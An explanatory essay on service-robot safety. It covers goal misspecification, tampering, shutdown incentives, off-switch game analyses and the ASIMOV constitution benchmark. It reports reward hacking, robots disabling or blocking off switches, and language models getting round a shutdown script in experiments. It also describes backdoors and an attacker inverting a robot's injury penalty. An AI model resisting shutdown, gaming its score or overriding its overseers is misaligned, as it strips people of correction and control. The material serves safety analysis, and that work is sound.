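# Can a robot built to serve people be made to harm them? Malicious programming, goal specification and safety limits

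## What a service robot is told to do, and what stops it

A service robot does useful tasks for people in settings other than industrial production, such as homes or hospitals. The draft robotics vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) lists cooking, food handling, cleaning, grooming, carrying things and giving physical support among these tasks. Much of this work brings a powered machine within reach of a person, and some of it requires the robot to hold a knife or a hot pan. The robot can injure or kill the person it serves if a part fails, if somebody states its goal badly, or if somebody deliberately changes its software. Measures that deal with the first two dangers do not necessarily stop a malicious programmer.

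Most of what engineers know about robot safety comes from factories. The same ISO vocabulary defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable arm with at least three programmable axes that automates work in an industrial environment. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, describes that environment as workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults (ISO, 2025). The standard does not apply in homes, where there are children and visitors, but the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) points out that designers of other robots can borrow its principles.

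An imaginary household robot has one arm on a wheeled base, a gripper, several cameras and a microphone. Its owner stands at the kitchen counter and asks it to fetch an apple and slice it beside her. Researchers have built working versions of most of the software such a robot would need.

### From the request to the motors

Speech recognition turns the owner's words into text and passes it to the planner, the software that turns a request into a sequence of robot actions. The planner is now often a language model. *HELP* (2025), a planner for household tasks, uses two. One breaks the request into unambiguous subtasks in plain language. The other translates each subtask into pseudocode, a list of steps that uses only actions the robot can perform. For a request to slice an apple, the list might be: go to the fruit bowl, grasp an apple, carry it to the board, pick up the knife, slice, put the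 knife down. *HELP* also ran on a real robot, which a person told in ordinary words to sort household items.

A sensible list of steps can still fail to match the kitchen if, for example, the bowl is empty or the knife is in the sink. *KitchenVLM* (2026) handles such mismatches with a feedback loop, in which vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text) compare the plan with the scene, check whether the robot can carry out a step, and write corrections. *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (2026) simplifies the problem instead by marking in advance where the robot should grip each object, which leaves the planner to work out what to move and where to put it.

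The planner produces what ISO's vocabulary calls a task program, the instructions for motion that define one specific task. The program lists a series of poses, the positions and orientations that the gripper must reach. In a factory, a trained person prepares such a program and can run it through to confirm the robot's path before anyone relies on it. The kitchen robot's planner writes a new program whenever somebody speaks to it, and nobody does a trial run first.

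Next comes the motion controller. It runs the control program, which the manufacturer normally writes before installation and which only the manufacturer can change afterwards. This program works out how every joint must turn, and how fast, to carry the gripper from one pose to the next. A little geometry shows why that stage needs limits of its own. Picture an arm with two segments of equal length, reaching outward along a straight line from the shoulder while the tip of the knife moves at a steady speed *v*. If θ is the angle by which the elbow bends away from straight, the elbow itself moves at

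*v* / (2 sin(θ/2)).

With the tip at 250 millimetres per second, the elbow moves at about 180 millimetres per second when θ is 90 degrees and about 1,430 when θ is 10. At full stretch the formula has no finite value. Engineers call that configuration a singularity, and ISO warns in its vocabulary that joint speeds near one can surprise an operator. A speed limit on the knife alone would not protect the owner from the elbow. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's technical manual, in the chapter *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, applies the limit of 250 millimetres per second to every part of a robot that is being taught.

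The actuators, usually electric motors, are last in the chain and convert energy into movement. Sensors in the joints measure how far each has turned, while cameras and force sensors collect information about the robot's surroundings. These data go back up the chain and affect the next command.

Some recent designs merge these stages. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* is a planner that leaves the movement to such a model. *H-VLA* (2026) divides the work similarly within one system, where one component predicts the gripper's next key position and another generates the motion to reach it. *Actions as Language* (2025) goes furthest, with a single model that writes the subtask, then a description of the movement, then the numerical commands for each axis, all as text. A second program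 could check that text and flag problems in it. But the same model produces every line, so an error or alteration in the model can affect the whole chain.

### Where the goal sits and where the limits sit

An objective is what the robot's software tries to achieve. It changes form on the way down. The owner supplies it as an instruction, the planner turns it into a target state (slices of apple on the board), and the motion controller may pursue it as a score, such as the time a movement takes. A constraint is a condition that the robot must never break, however much breaking it would help the objective. In the notation of motion planning, the controller looks for the trajectory τ that

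minimises *J*(τ), subject to *d*(*t*) ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub> at every moment *t*,

where *J* is the score, *d*(*t*) the distance between knife and owner, and *d*<sub>min</sub> the smallest distance the designer allows. No saving in *J*, however large, buys a centimetre of *d*. Had the designer added a penalty for closeness to the score instead, the robot could accept some closeness in return for a quicker slice.

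Designers can write a constraint as a sentence in the planner's instructions, such as one telling it to keep blades away from people, as a rule in a plan checker, or as a numerical limit in the motion controller. A plan checker is a separate program that judges planned actions and can halt them before the robot carries them out. Google DeepMind (2026) gives its reasoning model some of the checker's work: the model can refuse unsafe requests from the movement model and can call for a stop when a person comes too close. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a test the company built for this supervising role, which covers enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically feasible, and asking a human for clarification. Because the model must first judge that somebody is near, it may not call for a stop if it misjudges the scene or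 if somebody has altered it.

The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The law allows the component that performs it to be hardware or software. A safety function differs from the robot's other functions because nothing in the ordinary chain of command can overrule it. A clear example in OSHA's manual is the limiting device, which stops all robot motion at a boundary and is independent of both the control program and the application programs. On the kitchen robot, a laser scanner could watch the floor around the base and feed a circuit that removes power from the motors when someone steps inside a set distance. The arm would then stay still even if the planner kept issuing instructions to slice.

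Not all stops cut the power. In what OSHA calls a safety-rated monitored stop, the motors stay powered so that work can resume quickly, and any movement while the robot is stopped triggers an immediate full stop. An emergency stop requires a single human action, such as pressing a red button, so it is of little use to an owner who cannot reach the button.

Safety functions also vary in how independent they are. Many run on programmable electronics and have settings that someone must be able to change. ISO (2025) warns in its draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, that there are extra ways to defeat such functions unless designers restrict access to the safety software. It also asks designers to identify any safety function that is not separate from the machine's other functions. OSHA suggests that employers compare the checksum of the safety settings, a short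 number computed from them, with its value at the last inspection. If it differs, the settings have changed.

### Hazard and risk at the counter

The same ISO draft defines the terms for what these layers protect against. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. The knife is a hazard. When the owner stands within the arm's reach, she is in a hazardous situation, and if the arm swings towards her, that is a hazardous event. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on how exposed the person is, how likely the hazardous event is, and the person's chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A slower arm gives her time to step back. Slicing the apple across the room would almost eliminate her exposure, but her request to have it sliced beside her rules out this protection, the easiest one available.

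A safeguard is any guard, sensor or control that keeps people from a hazard, such as a hood over the blade or the scanner at the base. Under ISO's method, designers should first try to remove the hazard, perhaps by using an enclosed slicer so that the robot never holds an open blade. They then add safeguards for any hazards that remain, and only after that rely on warnings and instructions. The draft recommends this order because protection built into the machine's design tends to last, whereas safeguards can fail or be defeated and people may not follow instructions.

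### Fault, misspecified goal and tampering

ISO defines a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state. For example, if the force sensor in the robot's wrist drifts and reads too low, the controller keeps pressing after the blade has cut through the apple and could injure the owner, whose fingers are on the board. OSHA lists other causes of such accidents, including software errors, electromagnetic interference and worn parts that the operating program doesn't account for.

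A misspecified goal is an objective that leaves out or misstates something its designers care about. Here the wrist sensor works perfectly, but the robot's score rewards a quick, neat slice and contains no term for the owner's body, and the quickest route from the knife block to the board crosses the spot where she is resting her forearm. This could also count as a fault under ISO's draft, which includes deficient specifications among the causes of faults. The distinction is still useful because a technician can find a drifting sensor by testing it against its specification, but a robot with a misspecified goal passes that test, since the error is in the specification itself. Theorists also argue that such omissions are hard to avoid.

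Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a robot's program, model, settings or sensor data. In the kitchen, an intruder alters the software so that the arm carries the knife at full speed through the place where the owner stands. The change may show at once, or it may take the form of a backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen signal appears, so that the robot slices apples faultlessly for months beforehand. (Factory manuals can mislead on this point. OSHA's heading "unauthorized access" refers to a worker who walks into the robot's space, and has nothing to do with hacking.)

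ISO notes in its draft that a security breach introduces no new hazards, though it can set off hazardous events. For example, a robot's knife can already cut someone before an intruder tampers with the robot. A safeguard that limits what the knife can do to a person therefore doesn't need to determine why the arm is moving, and might work equally well against a drifting sensor, a carelessly designed score and a hostile programmer. But an intruder can also attack the safeguard. Engineers often protect people with two independent devices, assuming that both will seldom fail together. ISO uses the term "common cause failure" for the exception, in which one cause disables several items that designers had considered independent. Such causes sometimes arise by chance, and an intruder can also look for one deliberately.

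Tampering is also different from a harmful order given by an authorized user. If the owner tells the robot to cut a guest, nobody has changed the software, and the robot has understood her correctly. Passwords and access controls won't stop her, because she is allowed to use the robot. Protection has to come from a planner that refuses the order, a plan checker that halts the action, or a safety function that operates regardless of the instruction. The ISO draft excludes illegal misuse such as hers from the designer's risk assessment, but it does require designers to consider cyber threats that could affect safety. In an earlier technical report on machine security, ISO (2018) said only that it was reasonable for manufacturers to consider such threats.

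Designers do have to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use they did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. ISO's examples include carelessness, the behaviour of children, and taking the easiest way through a task. An owner who reaches for a slice while the blade is still moving is misusing the robot in this sense, and an owner who tapes over the scanner because the robot keeps stopping probably is too. The second owner disables a safeguard, as an intruder might, but means no harm. Under the draft, designers should consider people's incentive to bypass any measure that slows the work or is awkward to use.

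The robot may have up to five layers of protection to keep the owner's command from leading to an injury to her forearm: a rule in the planner's instructions, a plan checker, a limit in the motion controller, a safety function with its own sensor, and the physical design of the arm and blade. A rule in words might make up for a badly stated goal, but an intruder can remove it by rewriting the instructions. A weak motor limits the force of a blow whoever wrote the program, but a sharp blade needs little force to cut. Assessing each layer means asking which of the three routes to harm it blocks.

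## Why a goal that sounds safe can still lead to harm

Suppose the kitchen robot's designer wants quick service and scores each finished dish at 10 points, minus 0.1 for every second it takes. The gripper can bring the knife to the board along two paths. One stays clear of the owner and takes 20 seconds, so it scores 10 − 2.0 = 8.0. The other passes through the spot where her hand is resting and takes 12 seconds, so it scores 10 − 1.2 = 8.8. The software picks the path with the higher score and sends the knife through her hand, because cutting her doesn't lower the score.

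The designer could add a penalty for injury. Suppose the short path injures her one time in a hundred, because she usually pulls her hand away. A penalty of *P* then lowers that path's expected score, its average over many repetitions, by 0.01*P*, and the robot takes the long way round only if

8.8 − 0.01*P* < 8.0, which means *P* > 80.

With a penalty of 50, enough to cancel five finished dishes, the short path still scores higher than the clear one, 8.3 to 8.0. A penalty of 100 lowers the short path's score to 7.8, so the robot takes the clear path. But if a chair in the way stretches the clear path to 40 seconds, its score falls to 6.0, and the robot again carries the knife close to her hand. The right penalty also depends on the software's estimate of the risk. If it puts the chance of injury at one in a thousand when the truth is one in a hundred, the designer needs a penalty above 800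 even without the chair. In general, the penalty has to exceed the value of the time saved divided by the estimated chance of injury, and the designer can't know those figures for every kitchen. A fixed minimum distance between knife and owner doesn't depend on them, and some controllers can provably enforce one.

Researchers have made this mistake in published reward functions, the scores that driving software learns to maximise. For each function it examined, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving and staying parked score equally well. Even the most cautious function would score driving at least as highly as staying parked for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. This comparison is calculated from the reward function, not from any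 car's driving record. A lenient collision penalty might keep a beginner from learning never to move, but the penalty would then have to rise as the driving improved, and the paper objects that a true statement of the task shouldn't depend on how good the learner is.

### Side effects and reward hacking

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. It calls this a negative side effect, which can occur because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to everything else. The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage an electrical socket or a wall. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated tests, likewise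 notes that writing out every constraint is laborious and produces a brittle list. For example, the kitchen robot's minimum distance keeps the knife away from the owner but doesn't protect the owner from a hot pan.

It would be easier to penalise change in general, but Amodei and colleagues considered several ways of doing this and found problems with each. If the robot loses points whenever the room differs from its starting state, it will also resist changes that other people make, and might put back a bowl the owner has just moved. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not a safe baseline for a robot that is halfway through carrying something heavy. A third method is to penalise the robot's power to influence its surroundings. The standard measure of that power counts how many distinct outcomes the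 robot can select, so a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as a single yes-or-no choice. This penalty might also lead the robot to smash the vase early, because doing so removes its option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues wrote that none of these methods would replace extensive testing or careful thought about how a particular system could fail.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes reward hacking, in which a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. A cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess can switch off its own vision. If its score rises with the amount of bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, it can pour the bottle down the drain. A kitchen robot that lost points for every camera frame showing a hand near its blade could avoid the penalty by holding its own elbow in front of the camera.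 Similar solutions had already appeared in practice by 2016. One automated search for a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

The same paper observed that a machine has to compute its score in physical hardware, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that a capable enough machine could interfere with that hardware. Some sequences of actions end with the objective "physically replaced". The paper discussed a machine doing this to itself, because it covered only accidents and left security to other researchers, but an intruder could also replace the objective.

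### Asimov's laws

Designers can also state a limit in words. The best-known limits for robots are the three laws Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Asimov later added a law about harm to humanity that ranks above all three. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes both versions among its handwritten rule sets for robots, and researchers now test such rules on real models.

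Asimov used his laws to dramatise what goes wrong with such a system, as *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out, and never offered them as an engineering proposal. Most of the trouble comes from the word "harm". Read literally, the first law would forbid a car to brake hard even to avoid a collision, because the jolt could give its passengers whiplash, and would forbid a robot surgeon to make an incision. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) raises the question of whether a home robot should keep its owner indoors because the traffic outside is dangerous, when she could also be harmed at home.

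The same problem arises with the apple. Slicing it beside the owner carries a small risk, so a robot that took the first law literally would refuse. But then she may pick up the knife and cut it herself, which is also risky, and the law forbids the robot to let her come to harm through its inaction. The earlier score permitted too much, whereas the first law, read literally, leaves the robot with no permitted option.

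"Human being" is no easier to define. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a robot may have a wrong definition of the term or wrong information about who is human, and that robots in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* break the laws without knowing it. A kitchen robot that mistakes a sleeved forearm for a dishcloth could likewise injure someone without knowing it. The laws can also conflict, as when a robot must hurt an attacker to save a victim. One remedy the book describes is to give every outcome a numerical value. If a gunman and a victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, that takes nine numbers. Somebody has to choose them, which is the same difficulty the designer faced with the injury penalty.

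The second law, on obedience, raises a different problem. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) collects orders that a service robot might reasonably refuse. A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go when it isn't safe. A patient asks a nurse robot for water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. An alcoholic homeowner asks for a beer, and people will disagree about whether refusing is care or interference. The paper calls for a chain of command through which a user can override the robot's objection. That seems sensible when the robot is wrong, but anyone who gains the user's authority can use the same override.

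Even if the laws were perfectly defined, somebody would have to install them. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists, among the flawed assumptions behind Asimov's scheme, that programmers are both able and willing to build the laws in, but a malicious programmer may be able to do so and unwilling.

### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist shutdown

Neither scores nor rules cover everything, so the owner needs to be able to stop the robot. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a fixed goal gives the robot a reason to avoid being stopped, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The shutdown problem* quotes this line from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

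Russell gave a small proof of the point in an online exchange, reprinted as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A machine earns reward only for fetching coffee. Somebody nearby may switch it off first, with probability *p*, and the machine has a button that disables this person. If the coffee is worth 1, the expected reward is 1 − *p* for leaving the person alone and 1 for pressing the button, so pressing has the higher expected reward however small *p* is. The machine needs no fear of death or survival instinct to have this incentive. The kitchen robot's score creates the same incentive. Suppose an interrupted dish scores zero and there is a 5% chance that the owner will press stop during the 12-second path. The expected score is then 0.95 × 8.8 = 8.36. If the robot could block the switch in one second, losing 0.1 points, its expected score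 would rise to 8.7.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, replied in the same debate that the robot's incentive to avoid being turned off disappears once it has delivered the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off. That's true, but the owner is most likely to need the off button while the robot is still carrying out the task.

Thorstad (2026) gives a fuller reply in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that a machine may have many goals, and that staying on can serve one of them without serving the whole set, which might include respect for what people want. He also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers after someone makes a request. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. A robot's software could likewise rank finishing the dish above stopping, but reverse the order when the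 owner says stop. Russell's proof excludes this possibility because its machine has only one goal, so he and Thorstad disagree mainly about what goals real machines will have.

Experiments partly support each side. Thorstad discusses work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that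 much of the effect came from unclear instructions, and he rightly adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the task. He doesn't dispute that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he argues against the much larger claim that people would struggle to shut down a machine that was about to cause a global catastrophe.

Stopping depended on how somebody phrased the request, which is worrying for a robot holding a knife. An emergency button that cuts the motor power doesn't depend on phrasing, provided that the robot can't block or disable it. Russell's argument applies only to a robot that can block or disable the button.

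Theorists have looked for a goal that removes the incentive to avoid shutdown. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sorts the early proposals by whether they make the machine indifferent to shutdown, make it behave as though shutdown will never happen, or leave it uncertain about its own goal. More recently, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training machines to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. In small simulated grids, such machines did nearly as well as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, because they pass up good outcomes that need more time. A household robot built this way might be as likely to let its battery run down as to recharge it and finish making dinner.

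### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) presents the best-known version of the uncertainty approach. A robot is considering one action with value *U* to a human. The robot aims to produce value for her but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting her either permit it or switch the robot off.

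Suppose the kitchen robot is holding the knife over the apple and can't see whether the owner's fingers are behind the fruit. Slicing is worth +10 if the board is clear (probability 0.6) and −20 if her fingers are there (probability 0.4).

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an honest owner who can see the board is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she permits the slice only when it's safe.

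The paper's first theorem generalises this result. If the human permits the action exactly when it is good for her, deferring is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The advantage is the smaller of the expected benefit lost by switching off (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected harm from acting (0.4 × 20 = 8), so here it is 6. When the robot is almost certain of the outcome, the advantage is small but still positive.

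The robot gains from deferring only because her answer depends on the facts. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the robot would do better to turn itself off. The paper compares a random press to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing about whether its plan was good.

This partly makes up for what the designer's score leaves out. Nobody has to list hands, sleeves and hot pans in advance, as long as the robot allows for the possibility that something it has missed makes the action bad. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer and lowers the value it can produce. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot that is too sure of itself and one that is too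 hesitant to be useful.

### When an attacker gives the permission

Suppose an attacker answers in the owner's place, for instance through a hijacked phone app. The attacker switches the robot off when the board is clear and tells it to go ahead when the owner's fingers are behind the apple. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−20) = −8.

| The robot's choice | Honest, well-informed owner answers | Attacker answers |
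|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 6 | −8 |

The mathematics of the original paper already allows for this. When the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human permits an action worth *U*, π′ is the slope of that function, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term can only reduce Δ, so the robot can gain from deferring only if the average slope is positive, that is, if the human is generally more likely to permit better actions. An attacker is more likely to permit worse actions, which makes the slope negative, so the robot gains nothing by deferring to one.

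A robot that knew the attacker was answering would switch itself off and score 0, but the danger is that it may not know. If *q* is the chance that the attacker is answering, deferring is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 6 − 14*q*, which stays above zero until *q* reaches 3/7, or about 43%. A robot that maximised expected value would therefore keep asking for permission even if it thought there was a 40% chance that the attacker was answering. Its doubt about the goal, which protected the owner in the original game, does not protect her here.

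In the game, the person whose welfare defines *U* also controls the off switch. An attack splits these roles between different people. The theorem relies on permission from the person who will bear the result, or from somebody acting for her, and whoever gives it must be honest and able to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The toddler is honest and has plenty at stake but can't judge when to stop the car, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

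In an ordinary household, a robot's actions can also affect people other than its owner. If the fingers behind the apple belong to a guest, the owner cannot consent on the guest's behalf. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that serve several people with different interests. It notes that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and that people may gain by misleading the robot about what they want. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) examines whether deference survives when several machines act together. Engineers still need other means, such as authentication, to establish whose voice or phone the robot is dealing with. An intruder with deeper access could even change whose welfare the robot serves, and the robot would then defer to the intruder, as the theorem predicts.

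### Objections to the game's assumptions

Even a small chance of a wrong answer can remove a robot's reason to ask before acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob may book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Now suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or because she isn't truthful with him or with herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better on average not to ask once ε passes about 1.2%. A similar case can be constructed for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident that the booking is good for Alice.

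More damagingly, he sees no reason to think Rob's starting beliefs are easier to write down correctly than a reward function. The game was attractive because designers can't write down a correct reward function, but if answers may be misleading, whether Rob asks depends on those beliefs.

Some researchers regard disobedience of this kind as a strength. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want can always outperform one that follows their literal orders. They suggested that robots should decide when to obey but lean towards obedience. That may be right for a request to slice the apple thinly, but if a robot ignores an order to stop, someone may lose a finger, while a needless stop wastes only a minute. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that a robot can't work out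 from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how rational she is. If the owner stops the robot, she may dislike the plan or have misunderstood it, and the software needs some prior assumption to tell which.

The original game also assumed that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. Only the user knows which version she has, only the assistant knows which version the code fits, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Code for the new version crashes the old system and scores −5, while code for the old version fails harmlessly on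 the new system and scores −1.

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only when she has the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under the best joint policy, the assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a user who makes no mistakes and has exactly the same goals. More surprisingly, Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. In the kitchen, the robot feels the force on the blade and the owner knows where her fingers are, so each has information the other lacks.

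Real robots also make many decisions, and answering their questions takes effort. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines the consequences. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a robot learns a person's goal by watching and asking. A corrigible machine accepts correction or shutdown.) Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the robot proposes an action worth −1. The human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action was bad, but it stays on because some other action might be good in the remaining 99 rounds. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off" fixes this problem, but there is no such neat fix for the effort of answering questions. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be nearly useless, so the best policy will sometimes be to act on a reasonable guess. The paper describes these failures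 as somewhat reassuring, since the robots mostly pause or act cautiously and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation. In their model, the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere, and then decide what to do.

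*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises the objection most relevant to tampering. In its example, the robot's software has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a certain loss as a gain. In half of all cases, the robot's main action would lose the human 50 points. Both happen together 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points, and since no other case gains her more than 2, no instructions from her can make the robot worth using. Ordering it to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty software still ranks carrying on above every alternative. Carey then makes the response to a shutdown order automatic, bypassing the robot's reasoning. The human can now direct a working robot to a safe action worth 1 point and shut down a faulty one, for an average gain of 0.9. This improvement disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the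 automatic shutdown works.

Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He had programmers' mistakes in mind, but an intruder could reverse a sign on purpose, and the robot would behave the same way. His automatic shutdown relies on one small piece of software being correct, whereas the off-switch game needs all of the robot's beliefs and values to be correct. An engineer has a much better chance of checking and guarding the small piece.

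### Stating a goal and protecting it

Later theorists have improved on the simple penalty by ranking the robot's goals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) splits the robot's objective into five scores. Deference to people and access to the off switch come first, then truthfulness and low impact, and finally the task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can outweigh the scores above it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly argues for values under which no quantity of a lesser good adds up to a greater one. With a ranking like this, the designer of the kitchen robot would no longer have to guess whether an injury is worth 80 points or 800. Nayebi also proves that his guarantee extends to robots that learn each score with a small error.

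A proof of this kind covers only the objective the designer wrote, but the robot follows whatever objective is in its memory. With the original penalty of 100, the robot moved the knife the long way round because that path scored 8.0 and the path through the owner's hand scored 7.8. If an intruder turns the penalty into a bonus, the path through the hand scores 8.8 + 1.0 = 9.8, and the robot now gains by taking the risk. Wording the goal more carefully would not make this change harder to carry out. Protection depends on who can write to the memory, whether the robot detects an alteration before it moves, and whether anything outside the objective can stop the arm if the robot misses the change.

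## Tests of robots given goals and safety rules in words

If nobody has tampered with the kitchen robot, its behavior depends on what its designers and owner have told it and on how well its planner applies those instructions to what the camera shows. Researchers test this by asking models about pictures of hazards, having them control simulated robot arms and, occasionally, having them control a real robot. The results also matter for tampering, because an intruder has little need to disable a safety rule that the robot already fails to apply.

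### How a written rule applies to a scene

In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws "are in English". Language models have removed that obstacle. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall the remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which studies robot constitutions. A robot constitution is a list of safety rules in ordinary language that a designer places in front of every request to the model.

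To check a plan, the model receives the constitution, a camera image, a sentence of context and a proposed instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef has a customer waiting and is instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that this was a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first. The researchers also calculated a violation score from the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false". In a live video test, a user asked about using a knife on whatever lay on a chopping board. The score was 0% for a banana and 92% for a hand. A designer who wanted this check to stop a kitchen robot would have to choose a threshold between those scores without knowing how the model would score a half-hidden finger.

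To score such judgements, the team released the ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025. Its questions come from photographs of homes and offices to which an image generator added hazards, from US hospital injury reports, and from ethical dilemmas, many of them out of science fiction. The validation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels, and the score is the share of answers that match the labels. Without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6%. Asimov's three laws raised this to 85.1%, and the constitution that the paper ranks first raised it to 87.7%. (The paper's headline figure for that constitution, 84.3%, also averages in a trial in which the researchers told the model to swap good and bad.)

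That gain is modest, and part of it may come from the wording of the question. Without rules to consult, the model had to judge whether an instruction was "undesirable", which the paper calls more ambiguous. The top-ranked constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, and a robot would have to process all of it before each decision. On the questions based on hospital reports, Asimov's laws raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0% but lowered Gemini's from 89.7% to 87.6%. That part of the benchmark has only 163 human labels, so changes of this size amount to a few answers.

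The live test also produced some odd refusals. The model once objected to cutting the banana because a rule told it to take care with fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues note that some people would agree. The benchmark's score counts needlessly objecting to cutting a banana and failing to notice a hand as equal mistakes, so two constitutions with the same score could differ greatly in how many people they protect.

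Rules can also conflict or fail to cover a case. To limit conflicts, the researchers had a program assemble some constitutions one rule at a time, leaving out any rule that repeated or clashed with an earlier one. To find missing cases, a language model invented a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result, wrote an exception, and started again. Asimov's first law, for example, would forbid a robot surgeon to operate, so the model added an instruction to minimise harm. Five rounds of this raised the score of one machine-written set of 32 rules from 79.1% to 86.7%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%. The surgery exception shows one way an amendment might make things worse. It qualifies a constraint, "may not injure", with an objective, "minimise harm", which allows the robot to trade one injury against another.

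### Video, timing and the robot's own limits

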